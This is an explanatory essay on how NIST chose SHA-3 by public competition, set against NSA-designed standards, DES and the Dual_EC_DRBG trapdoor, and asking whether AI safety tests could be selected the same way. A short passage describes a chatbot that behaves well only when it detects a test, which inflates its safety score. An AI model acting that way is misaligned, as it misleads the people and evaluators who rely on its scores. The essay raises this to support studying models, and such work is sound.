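# Could AI safety tools be chosen by open competition, as the SHA-3 hash standard was?

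## What is a hash standard, and why compare it with AI safety tools?

SHA-3 is a hash function, a public procedure that turns data of any length into a short digest of fixed length. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards for the federal government, chose it through a public competition from 2007 to 2012. NIST's earlier hash functions had come from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Some people now wonder whether a similar competition could select AI safety tools, meaning software that tests AI models or inspects their inner workings. Many of those tools come from organisations with a commercial stake in the results.

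A hash function becomes a standard when a body such as NIST specifies it exactly, so that everyone's software computes the same digest from the same data. NIST's standards bind federal agencies, but NIST's *SHA-3 Project* (2017) notes that the information technology industry has also widely adopted its hash standard. A flaw in the standard would therefore affect systems nearly everywhere at once.

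### What a hash function does

People commonly use hash functions to check that a file is unchanged. A software publisher posts a file along with its digest, which for the common function SHA-256 is a string of 64 characters. A user downloads the file, runs the same function on it and compares the two strings. If they match, the file arrived intact, because any alteration to a document results in a different hash, as Route Fifty's *NIST says agencies should begin move to stronger hashing tools* (2006) explains. The user must get the digest by a route that an attacker cannot tamper with, since otherwise the attacker could replace both the file and the digest. Digital signatures rely on the same idea, with the signing software signing the short digest instead of the long document.

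Strictly, some alterations leave the digest unchanged, because there are infinitely many possible files and only a limited number of digests. The security of a hash function depends on whether anybody can find files that share a digest. A hash function has preimage resistance if nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen digest, and collision resistance if nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2005) called both tasks impossible in *Cryptanalysis of SHA-1*, then explained that he meant nobody can do them in any reasonable amount of time.

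The time an attack takes depends first on the length of the digest. A digest of n bits can take 2^n values. Suppose that the function has no weakness and its outputs look random. Someone looking for a preimage has to match one particular digest. Each attempt succeeds with a chance of 1 in 2^n, so the search takes about 2^n attempts. Finding a collision takes far fewer, because any two messages with the same digest will do. Among k messages there are k(k−1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with a chance of 1 in 2^n, so the expected number of matches is about k²/2^(n+1). That figure reaches one half when k is 2^(n/2). For example, a toy digest of 16 bits has 65,536 possible values, but 256 messages make 32,640 pairs, which gives about a 39% chance of at least one match.

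This is why cryptographers say an n-bit digest has only n/2 bits of collision resistance. Finding two messages with the same 160-bit digest should take about 2^80 attempts, roughly a million billion billion. Trying messages until two digests match is called brute force, and it works on every hash function. Cryptographers call a hash function broken when someone finds a method that takes less computation than brute force, even if nobody has enough computing power to run it.

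An attacker who writes two files with the same digest can get one approved and then substitute the other. When a reader of Schneier's blog objected that the second document would surely be gibberish, Schneier explained how both could be readable. The attacker writes one message ordering a broker to buy 1,000 shares and another ordering a sale, adds varying numbers of invisible blank characters to the end of each, and hashes an enormous number of versions until a buy order and a sell order have the same digest. A victim who signs that buy order has also signed the sell order. Another reader, Seth Ross, described a similar attack on voting machines, in which a dishonest developer prepares an accurate program and a rigged one with the same digest, has the accurate one certified, and installs the other.

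The first reader persisted, pointing out that a competent programmer could test for stray blanks. Schneier doubted that anyone could think of and test for every attack of this kind. He passed on the cryptographer Niels Ferguson's remark that it was impractical to analyse every place where a design uses a hash function just to learn whether a collision is dangerous there. Hash functions are what cryptographers call primitives, the basic building blocks of larger systems, and the people who build those systems mostly want to rely on them without having to check them.

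### The earlier standards and who made them

The family began with MD4, a fast hash function that Ron Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, published in 1990. He published a stronger successor, MD5, in 1992. In 1993 NIST issued the Secure Hash Algorithm, an NSA design built on the same principles as MD4, with a 160-bit digest. A revised version, SHA-1, replaced it in 1995, and the original is now known as SHA-0. The NSA cited a newly discovered weakness and, as Schneier recalled, refused to elaborate.

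The revision was tiny. SHA-0 cuts a message into 512-bit blocks and splits each block into 16 words of 32 bits. It expands the 16 words to 80, making each new word by combining four earlier ones bit by bit, then mixes the words one at a time into a running 160-bit value over 80 steps. The value left after the last block is the digest. According to Wang, Yu and Yin, in *Efficient Collision Search Attacks on SHA-0*, SHA-1 differs only in that it also rotates each new word by one bit position.

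Outsiders later worked out what the rotation was probably for. Without it, the bits in one position of the stretched words never mix with the bits in another, which leaves an attacker a small pattern to search. Xiaoyun Wang of Shandong University found an attack on SHA-0 in 1997 that needed about 2^58 operations, and Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux independently found the same route in 1998. The agency had therefore seen a real weakness some years before it appeared in the open literature, which is evidence of its skill. But outsiders were uneasy because they had been given the corrected design without an explanation of the error. Schneier wrote that cryptographers regarded NSA algorithms as "a sort of alien technology", handed down without explanations.

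The NSA also designed SHA-2, which followed in 2001. It is a set of functions with longer digests, of 256, 384 and 512 bits, and NIST added a 224-bit version in 2004. In *SHA3 Past, Present, and Future*, a talk on the competition, NIST cryptographer John Kelsey (2013) called SHA-2 a very different design from SHA-1, though it still processes a message block by block in the same overall way.

### The attacks of 2004 and 2005

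Kelsey summed up the mood of early 2004 as "we thought we knew what we were doing." That changed in August. According to the *SHA-3* page on the website Cryptographic competitions, Joux and three colleagues announced collisions in SHA-0 on 12 August, and on 17 August Wang presented collisions in MD5 and a faster way to find them in SHA-0. Joux's search had taken about 80,000 hours of processor time, equivalent to roughly 2^51 hash operations. Wang and colleagues soon reduced the number of operations to 2^39.

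On 25 August NIST (2004) told federal agencies that researchers had broken SHA-1 only in a weakened form, and that the results so far "do not call its security into question." Less than six months later Wang, with Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu, announced an attack on the whole of SHA-1. *Finding Collisions in the Full SHA-1* (Wang, Yin and Yu, 2005) estimates that the attack takes fewer than 2^69 hash operations, about 2,000 times fewer than the 2^80 that a sound 160-bit function should require.

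The method follows two messages that differ in a few chosen bits. A difference in one message word changes the running value. The attacker cancels that change by placing matching differences in the next five words, so the two computations agree again after six steps. Chaining these corrections across all 80 steps gives a collision. Each correction works only if certain bits of the running value are right. The attacker can ensure this in the early steps, because the first 16 words are free to choose. In later steps it depends on chance, so the attacker has to make repeated attempts.

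Earlier researchers had accepted three restrictions on where the disturbances could begin, and under those restrictions attacking the full 80 steps appeared to take more computation than brute force. Wang and colleagues dropped all three. This gave them patterns with far fewer disturbances in the later steps, but it made the early steps very messy, and they had to make those work bit by bit. About 70 conditions were left to chance. Meeting them takes about 2^68 operations and yields two messages whose digests almost match. A second message block then cancels the remaining difference, which takes about another 2^68 operations.

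They had found a collision only for a version of SHA-1 cut down to 58 steps, and they estimated the work the same techniques would need to break the full version. Schneier estimated that a purpose-built machine costing $25 million to $38 million could do 2^69 calculations in 56 hours, and advised people to migrate without panic. By April 2006 Wang had reduced the attack to about 2^63 operations, and NIST (2006) accepted it as practical even though nobody had yet completed it. (A team that included Google researchers produced the first full SHA-1 collision in 2017.) NIST said the attack mattered for signatures, timestamps and certificates, where one party prepares a message for another to sign. Many other uses do not depend on collision resistance and seemed unaffected.

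| Function | Published | Designer | Digest (bits) | Collision work expected | Collision work known by April 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 1992 | Rivest | 128 | 2^64 | real collisions found |
| SHA-0 | 1993 | NSA | 160 | 2^80 | 2^39 |
| SHA-1 | 1995 | NSA | 160 | 2^80 | 2^63 |
| SHA-2 | 2001 | NSA | 224 to 512 | 2^112 to 2^256 | no better than expected |

Nobody broke SHA-2: NIST advised moving to it quickly in 2006, and Kelsey could still write in 2013 that it looked strong. SHA-3 was meant more as insurance, a second function to hold in reserve. SHA-2 belonged to the same general family as SHA-1, so techniques similar to those used against SHA-1 might one day work against it, and Kelsey recalled people asking at the time, if SHA-1, why not SHA-2? When NIST opened the competition, it saw no specific reason to expect a practical attack on SHA-2 soon, but warned that a successful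 one "could have catastrophic effects for digital signatures" (quoted in Route Fifty's *NIST looks to cook up a new hash*, 2007). A 2015 policy note, which NIST (2022) kept in place, said there was no need to move applications from SHA-2 to SHA-3.

### The AI tools, and the comparison

An evaluation tool is software that runs tests on an AI model and scores the results. Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot would help somebody culture a dangerous pathogen. The tool sends the chatbot 500 requests for such help, collects the replies, marks each one as a refusal or as assistance, and reports a percentage. The 500 requests are the test set, which is separate from the tool. The same tool can run many test sets, and either can be faulty while the other is fine. If the requests and the approved replies are in the chatbot's training data, a problem called contamination, the score will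 make the chatbot look safer than it is even though the software works perfectly. A good test set will still produce a wrong score if the software counts any reply that opens with an apology as a refusal, including replies that go on to give the recipe.

Researchers use interpretability tools to try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A chatbot does a very large number of intermediate calculations to produce each reply, and an interpretability tool records them and searches for patterns with a recognisable meaning. In the example above, it might show that a pattern researchers associate with "this is a test" was active during most of the refusals. Researchers could not learn this from the percentage alone, because a chatbot that behaves well only when it detects a test would also get an excellent score.

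Few people can check a hash function or a chatbot's safety score for themselves, so they rely on whoever made the function or the safety test, and that maker may benefit from a flaw in it. An intelligence agency that designs a hash function could benefit from a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that only those who know a secret can exploit. Similarly, if a company trains AI models and also builds the tests, it could gain from a test that its models pass too easily. The parallel is inexact because a trapdoor takes deliberate work and is useful only while it stays secret, whereas a test can end up favoring its builders' models without anyone planning it, if the builders look harder for errors that lower their models' scores than for errors that raise them.

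A way of selecting such instruments would have to deliver a sound tool and give outsiders reasons to believe it is sound. Hash functions have not always met both requirements. In the summer of 2004, nearly everyone trusted SHA-1, although it had a serious flaw. SHA-2, which came from the same agency, held up, but in its first years people outside the NSA had little evidence of its soundness beyond the absence of a published attack. In the statement that defended SHA-1, NIST also asked for more published research on the newer functions, because such analysis "helps us continue to gain assurance" in them. According to Kelsey, much of the appeal of a competition was that it would produce a lot of this research, along with a design from the public cryptographic community and a record of how NIST had chosen it.

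## How did the SHA-3 competition choose one design out of 64?

NIST had run a similar competition before, inviting designs for a new cipher in 1997. Kelsey called that contest, which produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a big success. At NIST's workshops on hash functions in Gaithersburg, Maryland, in 2005 and in Santa Barbara, California, in 2006, participants encouraged it to hold another competition and had many ideas about the rules.

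In January 2007, NIST released its draft rules, *Announcing the Development of New Hash Algorithm(s)*, for public comment, and the comments changed how it defined security. NIST had planned to judge entries by how closely they resembled a random oracle, an imaginary function that gives a random answer to each new input and repeats that answer whenever the input recurs. No real function behaves like that in every situation. Cryptographers strongly criticised the definition as too subjective, so NIST replaced it with a list of specific targets (Regenscheid, Perlner and colleagues, 2009, *Status Report on the First Round of the SHA-3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm*).

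For an n-bit digest, NIST now expected about n/2 bits of collision resistance and n bits of preimage resistance. An entry also had to resist length extension, an attack in which someone who knows a message's digest and length, but not the message, computes the digest of a longer message that begins with it. SHA-2 is vulnerable to this attack, so protocols that use SHA-2 have to work around it.

### What NIST asked for

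NIST's *Announcing Request for Candidate Algorithm Nominations for a New Cryptographic Hash Algorithm* (2007) set the final rules, opened the competition on 2 November 2007 and gave designers until 31 October 2008 to submit. Anyone in any country could enter, as long as their documents were in English and contained nothing classified or proprietary.

Each team had to submit a complete specification, its reasons for all the important design decisions, and its own analysis of known attacks. It also had to supply code, with one version written for clarity and two for speed, and test values that others could use to check their own programs. To rule out trapdoors, the team had to explain where every constant came from and why the choice was not meant to make an attack easier. The NSA gave no comparable explanation when it corrected SHA-0.

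Submitters had to disclose any patents that might cover their design, and the patent owners had to promise everyone a free and irrevocable licence if the design won. The US government would not pay the winners. Losing teams got all their rights back, but nobody could withdraw an entry after the deadline.

NIST also encouraged designers to include an adjustable security parameter. A typical hash function scrambles its data by repeating the same mixing operation for many rounds. More rounds generally make the function harder to attack but slower to run. Teams that made the number of rounds adjustable had to recommend a value and justify it, and NIST suggested that they also name a value below which they expected attacks to become practical. Cryptanalysts could then practise on versions with few rounds, and NIST could later change the number based on what they found. NIST asked teams that didn't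 include a parameter to supply a weakened version of their design if at all possible.

NIST ranked security first among its criteria, followed by speed and memory use, and then by the characteristics of the design, chiefly flexibility and simplicity. It also wanted a function that was at least as strong as SHA-2, significantly more efficient, and different enough that a successful attack on SHA-2 would probably not work on it. A panel consisting only of NIST employees would decide, taking public comments into account, and NIST promised to publish its own analyses.

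### From 64 entries to 14

NIST reported that the 64 entries came from teams of between one and 15 people. The AES competition had drawn 21 entries. NIST took about six weeks to reject 13 of the 64 because they were incomplete or didn't meet the minimum requirements, such as supporting digests of 224, 256, 384 and 512 bits. At this stage it did not consider security or speed, even when someone had already published an attack on an entry.

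In December 2008 NIST posted the other 51 entries online, and cryptanalysts began trying to break them. The designers presented their entries at a conference in Leuven, Belgium, the following February. By July many of the designs were "broken or seriously dented", in Kelsey's words, and several submitters had openly conceded the flaws in their own designs. NIST had planned to choose about five finalists directly from the first round after a year. Because it received so many entries, it instead made an earlier cut to 14 designs on 24 July 2009 and added another round.

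The public record is thinner for this cut than for the later ones, because Regenscheid and colleagues give NIST's general grounds and its reasons for keeping the 14, but do not go through the 37 it dropped. NIST looked first at attacks, including partial ones of a kind that had led to worse attacks on older functions. It then required that a design could run about as fast as SHA-2 without cutting so many rounds that it was close to being broken. It also favoured variety, so that one new kind of attack would be less likely to eliminate most of the field.

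NIST kept some designs with known weaknesses. At Leuven it told participants that some attacks requiring very large computing resources might not disqualify an entry, partly because it wanted cryptanalysts to keep studying designs that were weakened but not clearly broken. Several of the designs it kept had hardly been studied. Regenscheid and colleagues knew of no outside analysis of one of them, Fugue, and hoped that advancing it would lead to some.

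### Changes between rounds

Submitters could not change their designs during a round, because cryptanalysts needed a fixed version to analyze. Before the second and third rounds, NIST let submitters make small changes, known as tweaks. Only they could propose tweaks to their design, and they had to justify each one. NIST could refuse any change large enough to require a major re-evaluation.

A tweak can repair a weakness, but it can also make earlier analysis obsolete. Adding rounds is the safest tweak. If cryptanalysts have broken four rounds of a ten-round function, their results still hold when the designer raises the total to 14. If the designer changes what happens inside each round, the old attacks may stop working only because nobody has adapted them yet. The new version would then look stronger than it is, and cryptanalysts would have less time to discover its weaknesses.

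All five eventual finalists made tweaks. BLAKE went from 10 rounds to 14 in its 256-bit version, and JH went from 35.5 to 42. Keccak went from 18 to 24 after Jean-Philippe Aumasson and Willi Meier, two of BLAKE's designers, found a statistical pattern in 16 rounds of its core. The danger was theoretical, because exploiting the pattern would have taken about 2^1024 operations, far more than a brute-force attack on any digest in the competition. Other researchers later extended this type of result to all 24 rounds, using about 2^1579 operations.

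The Grøstl and Skein teams changed the internals of their designs. One of Skein's constants was originally a string of alternating zeros and ones, which is unchanged by rotating it two places. Attackers had used this near-symmetry to follow a message and its rotated copy through up to 57 of Skein's 72 rounds. The designers substituted an irregular constant, and nobody published a comparable attack on the new version. Chang, Perlner and colleagues (2012), in *Third-Round Report of the SHA-3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm Competition*, judged that both repairs seemed to work and that most of the earlier analysis still applied with small modifications.

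### From 14 to five

The second round lasted until December 2010. Nobody completely broke any of the 14 designs, so NIST had to predict which ones later attacks might threaten. The reasons in the table come from *Status Report on the Second Round of the SHA-3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm* (Sönmez Turan, Perlner and colleagues, 2011).

| Design | Main reasons NIST dropped it |
|---|---|
| Blue Midnight Wish | Irregular structure with no simple way to add security; further attacks after a large tweak |
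| CubeHash | Symmetries that might help future attackers; slow on processors without vector instructions |
| ECHO | Poor speed overall |
| Fugue | Too little analysis to establish confidence within another year |
| Hamsi | Attacks that find a second input with the same digest as a given one; high memory needs |
| Luffa | Small security margin, even though few people had studied it |
| Shabal | Non-random patterns in its core that were cheap to detect |
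| SHAvite-3 | Weak component in the versions with longer digests; inefficient in hardware |
| SIMD | Very large circuits; symmetries |

NIST eliminated ECHO only because it was too slow, although it thought the design appeared simple and secure. Fugue had decent performance and a proof against one important class of attack, but NIST eliminated it because hardly anyone had looked for attacks on it. NIST wanted SHA-3 to last at least 20 years, and it was unwilling to treat the shortage of published attacks as evidence that Fugue was strong.

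During this round, NIST also gave up one of its original aims, a function significantly more efficient than SHA-2, because it found this was not easy to achieve with the security it wanted. It settled for finalists at least comparable to SHA-2.

### How close the attacks came

The five finalists were BLAKE, Grøstl, JH, Keccak and Skein. Cryptanalysts studied them for another 19 months, and no published attack came close to threatening any of them. NIST therefore compared the finalists by estimating each one's security margin, the share of its rounds that no published attack had reached. An attack on six rounds out of ten, for example, leaves a margin of 40%.

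NIST based its figures on collisions and near-collisions, in which two digests almost match, and counted only attacks that took less work than finding a collision by brute force. Chang and colleagues considered these attacks more informative than preimage attacks, which required far more computation and often improved only slightly on brute force. They added SHA-2 for reference.

| Function | Rounds attacked | Security margin | Part attacked | Work | Depth of analysis, as NIST judged it |
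|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keccak | 5 of 24 | 79% | Whole function | Done in practice | Medium |
| BLAKE | 4 of 14 | 71% | Component | 2^21 | High |
| SHA-2 | 24 of 64 | 62% | Whole function | Done in practice | Medium |
| Skein | 32 of 72 | 56% | Component | 2^105 | High |
| Grøstl | 6 of 10 | 40% | Component | 2^120 | Very high |
| JH | 26 of 42 | 38% | Component | 2^112 | Low |

The percentages aren't fully comparable. In the rows marked "component", the attackers worked on the compression function, the part that mixes one block of the message into the running value. They could also choose the starting running value, which the full hash function doesn't allow. An attack on six rounds of Grøstl's component is therefore less serious than an attack on six rounds of the whole function would be. The attacks on Keccak and SHA-2 didn't rely on this freedom, but their results differed. The SHA-2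 attack produced real collisions, while the five-round attack on Keccak produced near-collisions. The record for real collisions in the 224-bit and 256-bit versions of Keccak was four rounds.

The attacks also differed enormously in the amount of work they required. Researchers could run the attacks on Keccak, BLAKE and SHA-2 and show the results, but nobody could fully verify the attacks on the other three, because nobody can carry out 2^105 operations. Rounds also vary in size between designs. Grøstl has only ten, so an attack that reached one more round would raise the share of rounds attacked by ten percentage points, compared with about two for JH.

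A more basic problem is that the margin depends on how hard people have tried to break the function. Suppose two functions have 20 rounds each. Specialists spend three years attacking the first and break 12 rounds, which leaves a margin of 40%. Nobody attacks the second, so its margin is 100%, however weak it is. The margin can also mislead when people do try, if a design is so new that they first have to invent techniques for attacking it.

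Some finalists were more familiar to cryptanalysts than others. Grøstl borrowed heavily from AES, which cryptanalysts already knew well. BLAKE and Skein resembled many earlier hash functions, so attackers could start with existing tools. Keccak was less familiar. Chang and colleagues acknowledged that the gap between Keccak's large security margin and Grøstl's small one partly reflected how intensively people had studied each design.

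NIST's staff read the literature on each design and rated its depth, while admitting that other cryptographers might rate it differently. Counting the papers would not have worked, because a weak design may attract more papers by being easier to attack, and a tweaked design may attract papers that merely repeat old attacks on the new version.

JH shows how much the interpretation of a security margin could matter. In 2010 NIST chose it as a finalist partly for its "solid security margin". The best collision-type attack at the time reached 22 of its 35.5 rounds, leaving a margin of 38% by the later method. Its designer, Hongjun Wu, then raised the total to 42 rounds, and attackers reached 26, which again left 38%. In 2012 NIST considered this margin rather small and thought more study might reduce it further, since JH had received much less attention than the other finalists.

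A fast function with a small security margin can be given extra rounds and remain usable. JH and Grøstl were already the two slowest finalists in most software, so NIST doubted that it could fix their margins this way.

### Why Keccak won

On 2 October 2012 NIST announced that Keccak had won. Chang and colleagues called the decision very difficult and wrote that any of the five finalists would have been acceptable. Keccak had a large security margin after a reasonable amount of analysis, and its design was simple and flexible. In software it was roughly as fast as SHA-2. Its clearest advantage was in dedicated circuits, where it typically processed at least twice as much data as SHA-2 for the same chip area. None of the other finalists consistently beat SHA-2 on that measure. Keccak's advantage largely disappeared in very small circuits, where BLAKE and Grøstl did better.

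On the figures in the table, BLAKE had nearly as strong a case. Its margin was almost as large, cryptanalysts had studied it in more depth, and it was very fast in software. But BLAKE and Skein scramble data much as SHA-2 does, by combining additions, rotations and XOR, a bit-by-bit comparison. NIST thought a future attack on SHA-2 was more likely to work on those two than on the other three finalists. Keccak uses no additions and mixes data with simple operations on individual bits.

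This mattered because SHA-3 was meant as a backup for SHA-2 and would be of little use if it failed for the same reason. The argument for BLAKE would have been considerably stronger if NIST had been replacing SHA-2 outright. NIST also accepted a disadvantage by choosing a different kind of design. Chang and colleagues conceded that Keccak was somewhat less well understood than designs of the older types.

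Keccak's structure, called a sponge, is also unlike SHA-2's. It keeps a running value of 1,600 bits, combines each block of the message with one part of that value, and then scrambles all 1,600 bits in 24 rounds before taking in the next block. The rest of the value is called the capacity. An attack that ignores the details of the scrambling takes about 2^(c/2) operations for a capacity of c bits, unless the digest is so short that brute force takes fewer.

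The designers therefore set the capacity to 2n bits, so that an n-bit digest would have the full n bits of preimage resistance. With a 256-bit digest, the capacity is 512 bits, which leaves 1,088 bits for the message in each block. With a 512-bit digest, the capacity is 1,024 bits and each block holds only 576 bits of message, so the function runs at about half the speed.

In *Cryptographic competitions*, a survey of how such contests work, Bernstein (2024) argues that this requirement was a mistake. He calls 2^512 preimage security useless and says that requiring it made SHA-3 considerably larger and slower than necessary, which in his view delayed its adoption. Bernstein had a stake in the question because he designed CubeHash. He submitted slow "formal" versions of it to satisfy NIST's rule and recommended "normal" ones about 32 times faster, and NIST counted it against him that no version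 was both fast and fully compliant. But Kelsey, who worked on the selection at NIST, also said in 2013 that it was hard to see why giving up so much speed for this resistance made sense. A competition judges entries by its organiser's criteria, so a poor criterion will make every entry that follows it worse.

After the competition, NIST tried to relax the requirement, which set off a public dispute in 2013. The agency published SHA-3 in 2015 as Federal Information Processing Standard 202 (FIPS 202).

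### Who did the work

NIST's project page, *Cryptographic Hash Algorithm Competition*, lists 17 staff members. They did some cryptanalysis and speed tests, but by Kelsey's account people outside NIST did the overwhelming majority of the work, much of it unpaid. NIST's main job was to understand that work and decide. Chang and colleagues likewise wrote that NIST could never have run the competition without the published research.

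Volunteers organised much of this. A website called the SHA-3 Zoo collected the published attacks on each candidate. Bernstein and the cryptographer Tanja Lange ran eBASH, which measured speed. Programmers sent in implementations of the candidates, and eBASH compiled each one with many settings and ran it on many computers. The charts NIST relied on most showed the best-performing implementation of each candidate, so a team's slow code did not count against its design. A related project, XBX, covered small devices, and groups at George Mason University, Virginia Tech and ETH Zurich compared the candidates in hardware.

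These people were outside NIST, but many of them were competitors. Of the six SHA-3 Zoo organisers whom Chang and colleagues thank, five had helped to design a finalist: three worked on Grøstl, one on BLAKE and one on Keccak. Bernstein was measuring the speed of designs that competed with his own. Entrants also had good reason to look for flaws in one another's designs, as Aumasson and Meier did with Keccak. Such rivalry is less of a problem when others can check the result. If an attacker publishes two messages that collide, anyone can hash them to confirm it. Attacks that needed too much computation to carry out could not be checked this way, so NIST depended on published reasoning and peer review to assess them.

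Keccak's four designers all worked for chip makers. When NIST announced the result, it listed Guido Bertoni, Joan Daemen and Gilles Van Assche as employees of STMicroelectronics and Michaël Peeters as an employee of NXP Semiconductors. Keccak's biggest advantage was in hardware, which those companies make, but NIST had hardware measurements from several university groups and did not have to rely on the designers' own figures. The rules did not bar entrants with commercial interests, but they required all entrants to publish the whole design, explain its constants and give up any royalties if they won.

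## Was the NSA kept out, and did that make SHA-3 more trusted?

The rules of the SHA-3 competition did not exclude the NSA. In its November 2007 call, which does not mention the agency, NIST invited entries from "any interested party" and ruled out only classified or proprietary designs. In a bulletin the following May, NIST (2008) again called the process open and public. An NSA team could have entered if it published its whole design and explained its constants, as every entrant had to. None of the five finalists came from the agency, and there is no sign that it entered.

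### What the NSA could still do

The NSA could also have advised NIST on other people's designs. NIST ran the competition under the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, which also required it to coordinate with the NSA on cryptographic standards. The fullest public account of how the two agencies worked together is the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). NIST requested this review after leaked documents raised doubts about another of its standards. Seven outside experts, including the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, wrote separate assessments for it.

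A 1989 memorandum between NIST and the NSA set up a working group to review planned security techniques before NIST made them public. Each agency chose half the members. If the agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and it could go as far as the President. NIST could not act in the meantime. Felten thought people might have read this as giving the NSA a veto, which would have been inappropriate and possibly illegal. The agencies replaced the memorandum in 2010, halfway through the competition. The new version kept the review before publication, and Felten found it closer to the law, which required only that NIST consult the NSA.

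Nothing public shows what, if anything, the NSA told NIST about SHA-3. Chang and colleagues thank dozens of people by name in their report on the final round, but they do not thank the NSA. That is weak evidence that the NSA was not involved, because NIST admitted to the 2014 reviewers that some of the NSA's feedback on draft standards was not on the public record. NIST had also sometimes left out the names of NSA contributors because the NSA took too long to clear them for publication. The reviewers did not settle the question, because they concentrated on three other groups of standards and SHA-3 was still a draft.

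The competition limited what secret advice could achieve. Only the designers could propose changes to an entry during the contest, so the NSA could not quietly change Keccak's internals as it had changed SHA-0's. It could still have encouraged NIST to prefer one finalist, perhaps because it knew of a weakness that nobody else had found. But NIST had to justify its choice with published evidence, and it had said that any of the five finalists would have been acceptable.

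The NSA's advice sometimes made standards stronger, and Felten gave the change from SHA-0 to SHA-1 as an example. But the agency also intercepts and decodes communications, which is easier when a standard has a weakness that few people know about. An outsider who sees only the finished standard can't tell whether the NSA gave its advice to strengthen the standard or to make interception easier.

### DES, a public call with a private redesign

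NIST's first cipher standard shows that a public call doesn't prevent this problem. In May 1973 the agency, then called the National Bureau of Standards, invited proposals for a cipher to protect government data. It received few responses and asked again in August 1974. IBM offered a design based on its earlier cipher Lucifer, and in 1977 a modified version became the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

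The NSA worked on the design with IBM before the public saw it. Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, a once top-secret history written for the agency, recounts that the NSA tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. The key is the secret number that locks and unlocks a message. An attacker can always try every possible key, and each bit removed halves the work. A 64-bit key therefore takes 256 times as much work to search as a 56-bit key, and 65,536 times as much as a 48-bit key.

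Felten knew of no technical reason for the cut, since DES would have run just as fast with 64 bits. NIST no longer had a written record of how the decision was made. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had objected at the time. Bernstein recounts that at a government workshop in 1976, Diffie proposed a change that would have allowed a longer key. Representatives of Collins Radio and Motorola replied that DES was already close to the largest design that would fit on a chip, and that a longer key might delay manufacturing by one to two years. The bureau kept the short key, and NIST did not withdraw DES until 2005.

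The NSA also influenced the S-boxes, the tables that DES uses to replace one small group of bits with another. Nobody explained the changes to the public, and people suspected that the new tables hid a weakness. According to Steven Lipner, a Microsoft security specialist and another outside expert for the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, academic researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis well after DES became a standard. This technique follows pairs of messages with a chosen difference through a cipher, much as Wang later did with SHA-1. The researchers then realised that the new tables protected DES against it.

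So the agency had strengthened DES against a clever attack but weakened it against a simple one. Anyone could see the weakness by counting the bits in the key. The public call did not help the critics, because the bureau did not have to answer them.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and the trapdoor test

A trapdoor is harder to detect than a short key. Dual_EC_DRBG, the standard that led to the 2014 review, was a random number generator. Encryption software makes secret keys from random numbers, which usually come from a generator that keeps a secret internal number, called the state. The generator repeatedly uses the state to produce random-looking output and then a new state. Anyone who learns the state can run the same generator and predict all later output, including the keys.

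The NSA contributed Dual_EC_DRBG to an industry standards committee called X9, and NIST included it in its own standard in 2006. The agency also supplied the algorithm's two constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get another. Adding P to itself repeatedly gives multiples such as 2P and 3P. A computer can quickly calculate a very large multiple of a point, but no ordinary computer can feasibly find the multiplier from the original point and the result.

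At each step, the generator multiplies Q by the state and releases most of one coordinate of the resulting point as output. It also multiplies P by the state, and a coordinate of that point becomes the next state. This is safe if P and Q have no known relationship. But suppose that the person who chose them started with Q and set P equal to 5Q. The trapdoor then works like this:

1. The state happens to be 7, so the output comes from the point 7Q.
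2. The next state will come from 7P, which is the same point as 35Q.
3. The attacker sees the output, reconstructs 7Q and multiplies it by 5, which gives 35Q.
4. The attacker now has the next state, without ever learning that the previous one was 7, and can predict everything that follows.

Everybody else sees two points that look unrelated. The real multiplier could have more than 70 digits, so nobody could find it by guessing.

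The generator holds back 16 bits of the coordinate, which makes step 3 slightly harder. The attacker has to try up to 65,536 candidates and check each one against the next output, which takes a computer very little time. In 2006, researchers showed that the output was not quite random enough to pass statistical tests. Holding back more bits would have fixed this. It would also have closed the possible trapdoor, because each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. According to Felten, the NSA told NIST that the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

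NIST had already heard about the possible trapdoor in 2005, through the X9 committee. The committee and NIST added a method for generating other constants but still recommended the NSA's. Any product with Dual_EC_DRBG that went through NIST's validation programme had to include the NSA's constants. NIST told the reviewers that it had made no larger change because the Defense Department was already using the generator and a trapdoor seemed unlikely. NIST had no elliptic curve specialist on staff at the time.

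In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson publicly described the trapdoor, and Schneier wrote about it in *Wired*. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and had no plans to withdraw the generator. It kept that position until September 2013, when news organisations reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which described an NSA programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and it removed the generator from its draft standard in April 2014. By then more than 50 validated cryptographic modules included it, and some versions of RSA's BSAFE software library used it by default.

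Felten judged it highly likely that the NSA had created a trapdoor. Nobody has published the multiplier that would prove it, but he argued that NIST didn't need proof. A NIST employee told the reviewers that the agency had asked itself, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?", but that the better question was whether a NIST standard should contain any algorithm that could have one. Felten thought that including the NSA's constants would have been a mistake even if the NSA had been honest, because the possibility of a trapdoor gave people a reason to avoid the standard. NIST could easily have removed that possibility by choosing new constants at random in a public ceremony.

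This test is useful because it doesn't require guessing the designer's intentions, and it would work equally well for an AI safety test written by a company whose models it evaluates. But it can be harder to apply than it looks. NIST's digital signature standard recommends elliptic curves that the NSA generated by putting starting values, called seeds, through a public procedure based on SHA-1. The agency could not choose a particular curve this way, but it could choose the seeds. If it secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, it could have found a breakable curve by trying about a million seeds. Publishing the procedure did not rule this out, although Felten had no evidence that it happened, and researchers know of no class of weak curves large enough to make it practical.

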